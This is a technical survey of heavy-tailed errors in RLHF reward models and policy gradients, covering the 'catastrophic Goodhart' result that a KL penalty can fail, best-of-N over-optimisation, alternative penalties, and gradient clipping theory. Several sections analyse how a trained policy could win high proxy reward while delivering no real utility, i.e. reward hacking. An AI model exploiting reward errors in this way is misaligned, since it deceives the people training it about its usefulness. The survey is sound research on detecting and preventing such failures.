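Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its rewards from a reward model, a network fitted to human judgements of answers. Many reward models have no upper limit on their scores. The usual safeguard against their errors is the KL penalty, but Kwa and colleagues proved that it can completely fail to protect the policy when the errors are heavy-tailed in the wider sense.

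Kwa and colleagues write the recorded reward, or proxy reward, as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the error in its score. If $X$ is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average $U$ and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, yet be no more useful than the starting policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

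### High reward at almost no KL cost

The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a large threshold $t$ and a number $c$. Multiply the probability of every answer whose error exceeds $t$ by the same factor, so that these answers together have probability $c/t$, and scale all other answers down slightly to make room. Each boosted answer has an error of at least $t$, so together they add at least $c/t \times t = c$ to the mean. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

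$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $P(X>t)$ exceeds $e^{-\lambda t}$ for any positive $\lambda$ once $t$ is large enough. Then $\log(1/P(X>t))$ is smaller than $\lambda t$, and the KL divergence is smaller than $c\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain in expected reward stays at $c$ or more.

Suppose the error $X$ satisfies $P(X>t) = t^{-2}$ for $t$ above 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. Raising their probability to $10/t$, or one in a thousand, gives a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The proof guarantees that the mean error rises by about 10, but it actually rises by 20, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000. The table compares this power law with an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which the same change raises the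 mean by 10.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL cost, power law | KL cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0105 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If $V$ lies between 0 and 1, the policy in the middle row changes mean utility by at most 0.001, because it moves only a thousandth of the probability. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04, its penalty is 0.0004, compared with a reward gain of 20. A $\beta$ of 2,000 would be enough to cancel that gain, but not the gain of the policy in the last row.

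No $\beta$ is large enough. The policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If $U$ is heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the rescaling is impossible and the objective has no maximum.

A language model chooses tokens rather than whole answers, but the argument still applies. The reward depends only on the finished text, so Kwa and colleagues can derive the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution over answers. The per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole answers, which is small, so they are small too.

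### Light tails and independent errors

With light-tailed rewards, a small KL budget allows only a small gain. If the rewards are exponentially distributed, no policy within 0.0105 nats of the original can raise the mean reward by more than 0.15.

Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which weakening the penalty is safe. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimal policy's mean utility grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero. This is because $e^{U/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, and when $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$. The policy therefore favours useful answers as strongly as it would without error. If $V$ follows a standard normal distribution, the optimal policy's mean utility is $1/\beta$, which is 2 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 10 at $\beta = 0.1$.

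The theorem as stated also covers exponential errors, but its conclusion fails for them. If $X$ is exponential with mean 1, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite when $\beta$ is 1 or less, so no optimal policy exists. When $\beta$ is above 1, mean utility in the example stays below 1. The guarantee holds only if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, as the normal distribution's does.

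Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive a matching split for best-of-N selection, in which a system samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but it shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ nats, or 5.2 for $N = 512$, so it gives some idea of what optimisation within a KL budget can do. For bounded utility and independent errors, as $N$ grows, quality rises towards the maximum if the errors are normal, rises to a plateau if they are exponential, and eventually returns to the average for a randomly picked answer if they are heavy-tailed.

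How soon it returns depends on the tail index. In simulations with $N$ up to 512, quality rose and then fell for tail indices from 2.5 to 6, but with an index of 30 it was still rising at $N = 512$. A tail can therefore meet the definition of heavy and still do no harm at the values of $N$ used in practice.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that an answer's quality tells you nothing about the likely size or direction of its error. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They give an example to show that it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In the example, $V$ is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 for mediocre answers (those with $V$ between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. About one draw in 2 million is a mediocre answer with an error large enough to lift its score above 10, while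 only about one in 10<sup>23</sup> is an answer that is really that good. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore selects mediocre answers. The paper gives the limit of mean utility as 0. It should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, but utility stops growing in either case.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found signs of this kind of dependence in practice. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model answering it. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, with means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_W$ and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_W$, the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly

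$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_R-\mu_W)^2}{2(\sigma_W-\sigma_R)^2}\right)$$

When the means are 1 apart, $N^*$ is about 260 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is larger by 0.3, and about 270,000 if it is larger by 0.2. Beyond $N^*$, more samples make the chosen answer worse, even without a heavy tail.

### Whether training would find such policies

The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will reach them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty, and that utility might grow too. Bad policies may also be hard to find by sampling. The policy in the middle row of the table boosts answers that originally occur once in 100 million, so a trainer who samples a million answers has a 1% chance of seeing even one. The danger is probably greater when training can approach the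 extreme answers gradually, through milder ones of the same kind.

Kwa and colleagues expect trouble in two set-ups. In the first, the trainer caps the KL divergence or keeps adjusting $\beta$ to hold it at a target. Making the rare bad answers more extreme then adds divergence, which the policy can offset by giving those answers less often or by letting its ordinary answers slip back to their original quality. Once the rare answers supply most of the reward, letting ordinary answers slip loses less reward. In the second, the trainer passes the average reward through a function with an upper limit. When the result is close to that limit, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the KL divergence, which also returns ordinary answers to their original quality.

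### Measured tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia-1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha.

| Reward model | Texts scored | Distribution of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Ambiguous, with an outlier |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal |

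Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran a search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged 0.33. Llama would almost never write that text, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. In the power-law example, a divergence of 0.0105 nats brought a gain of 20.

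These results suggest light tails, but the evidence is limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible texts, and a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000. The measurements are also of the reward $U$, and Kwa and colleagues only infer from them that the error $X$ is probably light-tailed too.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such measurements go wrong. Zhou scored 30,000 texts from each of four language models with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier that outputs a probability. Bounded scores cannot be heavy-tailed, yet the estimated tail indices lay between 0.8 and 1.1, which would indicate heavy tails. The upper limit on the scores caused this error. After Zhou converted each score $s$ to $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which is unbounded, all four tails looked light.

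The small pilot sample was also misleading. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to lower the tail index from 1.46 to 1.03, but with 30,000 prompts, still using the unconverted scores, the two values were 1.10 and 1.09. Zhou also used a language model to score each text by how improbable its tokens were, but the standard tail model did not fit those scores at any threshold. Neither scorer is a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. Zhou regards the light tails reported in 2024 as consistent with the corrected Detoxify results.

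A light tail is little evidence that the highest scores go to good answers. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. One of the six involved Starling-7B, from the family that had looked light-tailed in 2024. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The spread of the highest scores predicted no better than chance where limiting $N$, the number of answers to choose from, would help. Finding such failures requires answers already marked right or wrong.

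Leo Gao and colleagues reported in 2023 that optimising against a small reward model first raises true quality and then lowers it. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not produce this decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to have features people dislike.

### What the alternatives give up

The simplest remedy is a bounded reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy with KL divergence $D$ from the reference policy can raise the mean reward by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so a divergence of 0.0105 nats allows a gain of at most about 0.07. Bounding the reward does not help when a verifier regularly passes the same wrong answer. It also has no effect on best-of-N selection if it preserves the order of the scores, because the same answer still ranks first.

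Bounding the reward also discards information when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Suppose a trade earns 1 with a probability of 99% and loses 1,000 otherwise. The average trade loses about 9, but if the trainer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the recorded average is a gain of 0.98. Researchers have long clipped score changes to that range when training agents on Atari games, but game scores don't include ruinous losses.

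Another remedy replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a)^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) - 1$, which penalises boosting very rare answers much more heavily. The power-law policy with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats has a chi-squared divergence of 100, and this stays at 100 when the threshold is 1,000,000. The mean reward can rise by at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound protects against power laws with finite variance. With a tail index of 1.5, the same construction has a chi-squared divergence of about 1 at a threshold of 10,000 and 0.1 at 1,000,000, so the chi-squared penalty fails as well.

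Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) explain in *Best-of-Tails* that a KL penalty weights answers exponentially by reward, whereas a chi-squared penalty weights them linearly. When they tested selection from up to 1,024 answers, true quality under KL weighting often rose and then fell. Chi-squared weighting avoided the fall but was more cautious and stopped improving early. Their method estimates the shape of the tail for each prompt and chooses a penalty between the two, which gave higher quality than chi-squared weighting and avoided the later decline. However, they define a heavy tail as many answers scoring close to the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tests do not cover rare, enormous errors. The tail estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

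*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also applies its penalty, the chi-squared divergence, to occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation, instead of to the probabilities of single actions. The difference matters in long tasks. A robot with a 1% chance of a wrong turn at each of 500 steps is 99% likely to take at least one, although its behaviour at any single step has barely changed. In every environment tested, training without a penalty led to reward hacking, meaning high recorded reward without the intended result. The paper reports that the new penalty helped, though it is harder to implement than a penalty on actions. Applying a KL penalty to occupancy measures would not be enough, since Kwa and colleagues note that their result also covers that case.

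Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the explicit KL penalty and change the objective. They assume that the scores of all possible answers to a prompt may be wrong by a total of $\delta$. For each policy, they consider the errors that would leave it furthest behind the best policy for the corrected scores, then choose the policy with the smallest such shortfall. The method does this by adding a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. Its peak score on a separate reward model, which stood in for human judgement, was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A standard robust objective, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached 0.79.

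The protection depends on $\delta$. With two possible answers, the formula gives the higher-scoring one a probability of $1/2 + g/(2\delta)$, up to a maximum of 1, where $g$ is the difference between the scores. If $g$ is 0.5, the probability is 62.5% for $\delta = 2$ and 52.5% for $\delta = 10$. An answer that scores 10,000 higher than the other because of an error gets a probability of 1 unless $\delta$ is above 10,000, and a $\delta$ that large would make the policy choose between two ordinary answers almost at random.

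## Where outliers in the policy gradient come from

A wrong reward reaches the policy only through the gradient, where it affects one of three factors. The gradient of the importance ratio equals the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, so without clipping, one sampled action contributes

$$g_t = \hat A_t \times \rho_t \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Any of these three factors can be extreme, even when every reward is correct. If they are independent, and one follows a power law while the other two have light tails, the product has the same tail index as the heavy-tailed factor, so a remedy has to act on that factor.

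### Robot control without clipping

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization’s Heavy-tailed Gradients*, looked for the cause of these outliers in eight control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including Hopper, where the policy has to make a one-legged robot hop forwards. They trained with PPO but removed all its clips, because clipping would cut off the outliers they wanted to measure.

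Their measure was the fourth root of the kurtosis. For a quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$\kappa = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(X-\mu)^4\right]\right)^{1/4}}{\sigma}$$

The fourth power gives outliers heavy weight. A normal distribution has a $\kappa$ of about 1.31, and higher values indicate heavier tails. Each estimate used 64 samples, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed 2.81. It reaches that maximum when 63 values are equal and one is different, no matter how large the difference is. The measure can therefore detect outliers, but it is a poor guide to whether the variance is infinite.

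The gradients of the policy network, or actor, had the heaviest tails. On fresh data, where the importance ratio is exactly 1, the outliers came from the advantages, chiefly large negative ones. A likely reason is that robots can fall over. A robot that would normally collect another 3,000 points loses nearly all of them in a fall, while a single good step may gain only a few points. If so, a fall loses more points as the policy improves.

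PPO then reuses the data for further updates, and the ratios become a second source of outliers. The tails grew heavier as the trained policy moved away from the policy that collected the data. To study the two sources separately, Garg and colleagues also trained with clipped advantages and with 20 and 30 passes over each batch. They conclude that PPO's usual clips serve mainly to offset heavy tails.

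PPO's clip on the ratio would not remove all of these outliers, because it has no effect when the policy changes in the wrong direction, such as by making an action with a negative advantage more likely. For example, a ratio of 50 and an advantage of −100 contribute −5,000 to the objective.

### A geometric median instead of three clips

If the clips mainly protect against outliers, a robust average should be able to replace them. Garg and colleagues tested this by removing three clips and combining the gradients with a geometric median of means. The method has three steps:

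1. Split the sampled gradients into eight blocks and average each block, which gives $g_1,\dots,g_8$.
2. Find the vector with the smallest total distance to these averages, $\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_j \lVert g - g_j\rVert$.
3. Pass $\hat g$ to the optimiser in place of the ordinary average.

The ordinary average minimises the total squared distance to the block averages, so a block pulls on it in proportion to how far away it is. The geometric median minimises the total unsquared distance, so every block pulls equally hard. For example, if 63 of 64 gradients are 1 and the last is 1,000, the ordinary average is 16.6. If the gradients are split into eight blocks of eight, seven block averages are 1 and the other is 125.9. Their geometric median, which in one dimension is the ordinary median, is 1. Up to three of the eight blocks can contain outliers of any size without moving the estimate arbitrarily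 far.

The new method matched standard PPO on seven of the eight tasks, all but Hopper, and needed less tuning. This supports the conclusion about the clips, because a robust average handles outliers but does not directly limit how far the policy moves.

This discards information when the rare extreme values are real, as clipping the share trader's rewards does. Suppose 63 gradients are +1 and the last, after a fall, is −100. The average of all 64 is −0.58, but the median of the block averages is still +1, so the policy learns to take the action more often. Since the outliers in these tasks were mostly negative advantages, some of them probably carried this kind of information.

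### The tail of a Gaussian importance ratio

For policies that draw each motor command from a normal distribution, a short calculation gives the tail index of the ratio. Let the sampler have standard deviation $s_2$ and the trained policy $s_1$, with the same mean. For an action that lies $z$ of the sampler's standard deviations from the mean, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{s_2}{s_1}\exp\left[\frac{z^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2}\right)\right]$$

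If $s_1$ is larger than $s_2$, the ratio grows exponentially with $z^2$. The probability of an action that far out shrinks exponentially with $z^2$ too, roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. To find how often the ratio exceeds $t$, solve $\rho = t$ for $z^2$ and substitute:

$$z^2 = \frac{2\ln(t\,s_1/s_2)}{1-s_2^2/s_1^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\rho>t) \approx \left(\frac{t\,s_1}{s_2}\right)^{-a}, \qquad a = \frac{s_1^2}{s_1^2-s_2^2}$$

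The approximation leaves out a factor that changes more slowly than any power of $t$, so the tail is a power law with index $a$, even though both distributions are light-tailed.

The table gives the index and the variance of the ratio for one motor, and the variance for a robot with 17 independent motors whose spreads have all grown by the same factor.

| $s_1/s_2$ | Tail index | Variance, 1 motor | Variance, 17 motors |
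|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.8 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.11 | 5.2 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 242 |
| 1.4 | 2.04 | 2.6 | 2.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | infinite | infinite |

The variance becomes infinite once the policy's spread reaches $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times the sampler's. Adding motors doesn't change the index, but the ratio for the whole action is the product of the ratios for each motor, so small mismatches in many motors can make the variance very large well before the spread reaches that point.

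An infinite variance may not be apparent at first. With one motor and a spread 1.5 times the sampler's, the ratio exceeds 100 only about once in 46,000 actions, so most batches would look harmless and the variance computed from them would be moderate.

The power law also requires the trained policy to be wider than the sampler. If it is narrower, the ratio has an upper limit. If the spreads are equal and only the mean has moved, the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed. The ratio is then heavy-tailed only in the broader sense, and all its moments are finite.

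### Noise and signal near the optimum

A narrowing policy avoids this power law but increases the third factor. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the gradient of the log-probability of an action $a$ with respect to $m$ is $(a-m)/s^2$. Actions typically lie about $s$ from the mean, so the gradient is typically about $1/s$ in size, and halving $s$ doubles it.

Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied what this does to REINFORCE. They divide the variance of the gradient estimate $\hat G$ by the squared length of the true gradient:

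$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat G - \nabla J\rVert^2\right]}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward. At a noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) of 100, the noise in one estimate is typically ten times as long as the gradient. Averaging $N$ independent estimates divides the NSR by $N$.

A small example shows why the NSR can rise as the policy improves. Suppose the policy picks a number $a$ and receives the reward $-1-a^2$. The best choice is always 0, which still gives a reward of $-1$. The true gradient with respect to the policy's mean $m$ is $-2m$. The table shows a policy whose mean and spread shrink together, and the effect of subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the average reward.

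| Mean and spread | NSR, no baseline | NSR, baseline 0.1 too high | NSR, exact baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 2,700 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 25 million | 250,000 | 4.5 |

Without a baseline, a trainer needs about 2,700 samples in the second row and 25 million in the third before the noise is as small as the gradient. The fixed cost has no bearing on which action is better, but REINFORCE multiplies it by a random number of typical size $1/s$, while the gradient shrinks towards zero. An exact baseline removes the problem, but one with a fixed error only postpones it, as Han and Yang point out for learned value networks.

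In the one-step problems, the unavoidable penalty comes from the starting position. When the spread of starting positions, $\sigma_0$, is much larger than the spread of actions, $\sigma$, the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) grows in proportion to $\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2$. If actions are penalised, the best policy in these linear problems has no spread, so successful training moves the policy towards the noisiest region. The variance also grew exponentially with the number of steps in unstable systems, but it stayed bounded in systems that the policy stabilised.

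Han and Yang then followed three optimisers on a task of steering a body's position and velocity for 30 steps. Training converged smoothly with exact gradients. With sampled gradients, both plain gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, began to oscillate once the NSR was high.

On another small system, small batches and a high learning rate led to collapse. A single noisy step near the optimum reduced the policy's spread, which raised the NSR, and performance fell. A larger batch delayed the collapse, and using the exact gradient prevented it. This is good evidence that sampling noise caused the collapse, at least in a system small enough for exact calculation. For neural-network policies, including ones for Hopper and another MuJoCo task, the experiments showed only that reward and NSR fluctuated together near the optimum.

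An entropy bonus helps by making the best spread larger than zero. Han and Yang's formulas can give the bonus size needed for a desired NSR, but a few unlucky updates can still push the spread far below its target.

These outliers can occur without a power-law distribution. In the example above, the gradient estimate is a polynomial in a normally distributed variable, so all its moments are finite and larger batches reduce the noise at the usual rate.

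Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the network's scores for those tokens is never longer than $\sqrt{2}$. The NSR can still rise. For the two-answer policy from the beginning, with rewards of 0 and 1 and an exact baseline, the NSR is 1.3 when the policy is right 25% of the time and 97 when it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, almost all of the gradient comes from the rare wrong answers, and many batches contain no wrong answers.

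### Whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed at all

Researchers have argued about the tails of gradient noise for longer in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning. Supervised training estimates the gradient from a random batch of labelled examples, and the noise is the difference between this estimate and the gradient over the whole dataset.

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, claimed that this noise has infinite variance. They modelled it with stable distributions, a family in which the sum of $K$ independent copies has the same shape as one copy, stretched by $K^{1/\alpha}$. The normal distribution is the member with $\alpha = 2$, and for smaller values $\alpha$ is the tail index. It can be estimated from how much sums are stretched:

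$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{\text{average of }\log|\text{sum of }K\text{ values}| \;-\; \text{average of }\log|\text{single value}|}{\log K}$$

They pooled the noise of every parameter in every batch and applied the formula to the combined values. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the index was between 1.0 and 1.2 in all but the smallest networks. Larger batches did not raise it, although averaging should bring noise with finite variance closer to a normal distribution.

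Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, got a different result with another method. Every 100 updates, they computed the noise of 1,000 random batches, projected it onto 1,000 random directions and tested each projection for normality. With batches of 4,096 examples, the noise looked normal throughout training. With batches of 32 it never did, and with 256 it looked normal at first but not later. If the noise at 32 followed a stable distribution with an index below 2, averaging over larger batches would preserve the index, so the noise at 4,096 could not look normal. However, the test can miss outliers in a few parameters, because each projection combines a very large number of parameters.

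Panigrahi and colleagues also objected that the formula assumes stable, independent and identically distributed values, which a network's parameters are not. For example, suppose each sum contains 100 independent, normally distributed values, 99 with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 100. The sum has a standard deviation of about 100, while a typical value is about 1 in size, so the formula gives an index of 1.01 even though no value has a heavy tail. Garg and colleagues report a similar failure, in which normal noise confined to a few directions had an estimated index of 1.1.

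Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to sample gradients across parameters or across iterations. *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) argues that the noise appears to follow a stable distribution only when researchers compute the tail index across parameters. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) tested both kinds of sample on the same model. Gradients sampled across parameters followed a power law in 81.8% of iterations. Those sampled across iterations were normally distributed for 66.8% of the parameters and followed a power law for none.

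A power law across iterations matters more for training stability than one across parameters, because it means that an occasional batch produces an enormous update. A power law across parameters may only mean that some parameters always have much larger gradients than others, which an optimiser can handle with separate step sizes.

*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the variance of the gradient noise is finite throughout training. This is strictly true of any fixed dataset, because it contains finitely many batches, but the noise could still be effectively heavy-tailed, as a bounded reward can be.

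Tails are hard to identify even with the right sample, because the values that distinguish them are the rarest. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) simulated a one-parameter process known to produce a power law. After 10 million iterations, a statistical test still could not rule out a lognormal tail, whose moments are all finite. The tail of the gradient noise also can't be inferred from the tail of the parameters. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) shows that parameters can follow a power law even when the gradient noise has finite variance, provided the size of the noise depends on the parameters' current values.

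### Measurements in language models

Four papers from 2026 report measurements for language models, and these measurements have some of the same problems. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) used the formula of Şimşekli and colleagues on nanoGPT, a small model trained on web text, and found heavy tails both at the start and after 4,000 updates. It also plotted the noise of randomly chosen parameters and found more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The plots are stronger evidence because no plot mixes parameters of different scales.

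*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated the index for each type of weight matrix in a 287-million-parameter model. It was near 2 for the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and between about 1.18 and 1.27 for the output matrices of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The paper calls these estimates descriptive. They pool the entries of each matrix, so differences in scale among the entries could explain some of the gap. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter model on 1.4 billion tokens and found its measurements consistent with an index of about 1.5.

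*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) made the more relevant comparison between batches. At five points during fine-tuning, it computed the length of the gradient error for every batch of four examples, using 1,239 batches from one dataset and 420 from another. It then compared histograms of these lengths with those simulated from a fitted model. Because the model has infinite variance by construction and the comparison keeps only simulated values within the range of the plotted data, a close match would provide little evidence about the far tail.

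*Open Problem* (2026), a paper on the AdamW optimiser, calls heavy-tailed gradient noise ubiquitous in modern machine learning. That claim is too strong if it means infinite variance between batches, because none of these measurements shows that the variance is infinite.

The four papers also trained on fixed data, where there are no advantages or importance ratios, so their indices cannot simply be applied to PPO or GRPO. To find the source of outliers in those algorithms, a trainer would have to record the three factors separately for each token and compare them across batches.

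## Clipping, normalisation and robust averages

When one sampled gradient is thousands of times larger than the rest, it determines both the size and the direction of the update. Practitioners usually respond with clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a limit. Most of the theory of clipping concerns minimising a loss with noisy gradients. It carries over to policy training if the loss is the negative expected reward.

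### Plain gradient descent with infinite variance

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple $\eta$ of each noisy gradient from the parameters, however long that gradient is. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, give a short argument that this can fail. Let the loss be $x^2/2$, whose gradient is $x$, and let the noise $\xi$ average zero. One step and its expected square are

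$$x_{k+1} = (1-\eta)x_k - \eta\xi_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_{k+1}^2] = (1-\eta)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_k^2] + \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]$$

If the noise has infinite variance, the last term is infinite for any learning rate fixed in advance, so the expected squared gradient is infinite after every step.

Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2025), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, object that the example shows failure by only one measure, the expected square of $x$. If $\eta$ is $1/k$ at step $k$, then $x$ equals minus the average of the noise so far. When the noise follows a power law with index 1.5, that average shrinks at the cube-root rate described earlier, even though its expected square stays infinite. They prove that on convex (bowl-shaped) losses, plain SGD converges as fast as any method can, provided the measure of error has a finite mean.

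Unlucky runs remain a problem. If the noise follows the power law from the table in the first section, shifted to average zero, at least one run in a thousand is more than 19 away from the optimum after 100 steps. Neural networks also have non-convex losses, and Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that SGD is slower on these than clipping or normalisation. If the noise has a finite moment of order 1.5 but infinite variance, halving the gradient takes 64 times as many samples with SGD and 32 times as many with the other two methods. Cutting the share of failed runs to a tenth multiplies the lower bound for SGD by 100, while for normalised methods the number of samples needed grows only with a power of a logarithm.

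### Less variance at the price of bias

Gradient clipping rescales a gradient $g$ whose length exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ and leaves all others alone:

$$\mathrm{clip}(g,\lambda) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) g$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for SGD with this change. It assumes that the loss $f$ has a lower bound, that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and that the estimate $g$ is right on average. Instead of a finite variance, it assumes only that for some $p$ above 1 and at most 2,

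$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g - \nabla f(x)\rVert^p\right] \le \sigma^p \quad \text{for every } x$$

With a learning rate and threshold chosen to suit $L$, $\sigma$, $p$ and the number of steps $K$, the average length of the true gradient over the run is then at most of order

$$K^{-(p-1)/(3p-2)}$$

This is $K^{-1/4}$ when the variance is finite and $K^{-1/5}$ when $p$ is 1.5. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve a better dependence on $K$ under the same assumptions.

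Clipping biases the gradient, because it shrinks large values that contribute to the true mean. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for noise with tail index $a$ between 1 and 2 and a clipping threshold $\lambda$, this bias is at most proportional to $\lambda^{-(a-1)}$ and the mean squared error of a single clipped gradient is at most proportional to $\lambda^{2-a}$. At $a = 1.5$, quadrupling the threshold halves the bound on the bias and doubles the bound on the error.

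The table shows the effect of clipping on the power law from the first section, which has a true mean of 3. The last two columns give the root mean square error of the clipped average, which includes both bias and random error.

| Threshold | Bias | Error, 100 draws | Error, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 100 | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | −0.06 | 1.07 | 0.12 |
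| 10,000 | −0.02 | 1.97 | 0.20 |

More data reduces the random error but not the bias, so the best threshold rises with the number of draws. Nekrasova and colleagues prove the corresponding result for clipped SGD on convex losses. With a fixed threshold, the method reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the clipping bias, and their lower bounds show that this is unavoidable. If the threshold is instead set in proportion to $K^{1/a}$, where $K$ is the planned length of the run, the error falls at the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors.

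Policy training can violate the assumptions of these theorems. Zhang and colleagues assume that one $\sigma$ holds for all parameter values, but the gradient of the log-probability grows without limit as a robot policy's action distribution narrows. They also assume that the gradient estimate is correct on average, which is no longer true of PPO after its first update on a batch.

The evidence that heavy tails explain why such methods work is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the gradient error batch by batch. For BERT, a language model, the estimated variance had not settled after nearly 10 million samples, whereas for an image classifier it had. They proposed heavy tails as one reason Adam outperforms SGD on BERT. However, *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) cites a later experiment by Kunstner and colleagues in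 which Adam kept its advantage when gradients were computed on the full dataset. Those gradients have no sampling noise, so heavy tails cannot fully explain Adam's advantage.

### Normalised steps

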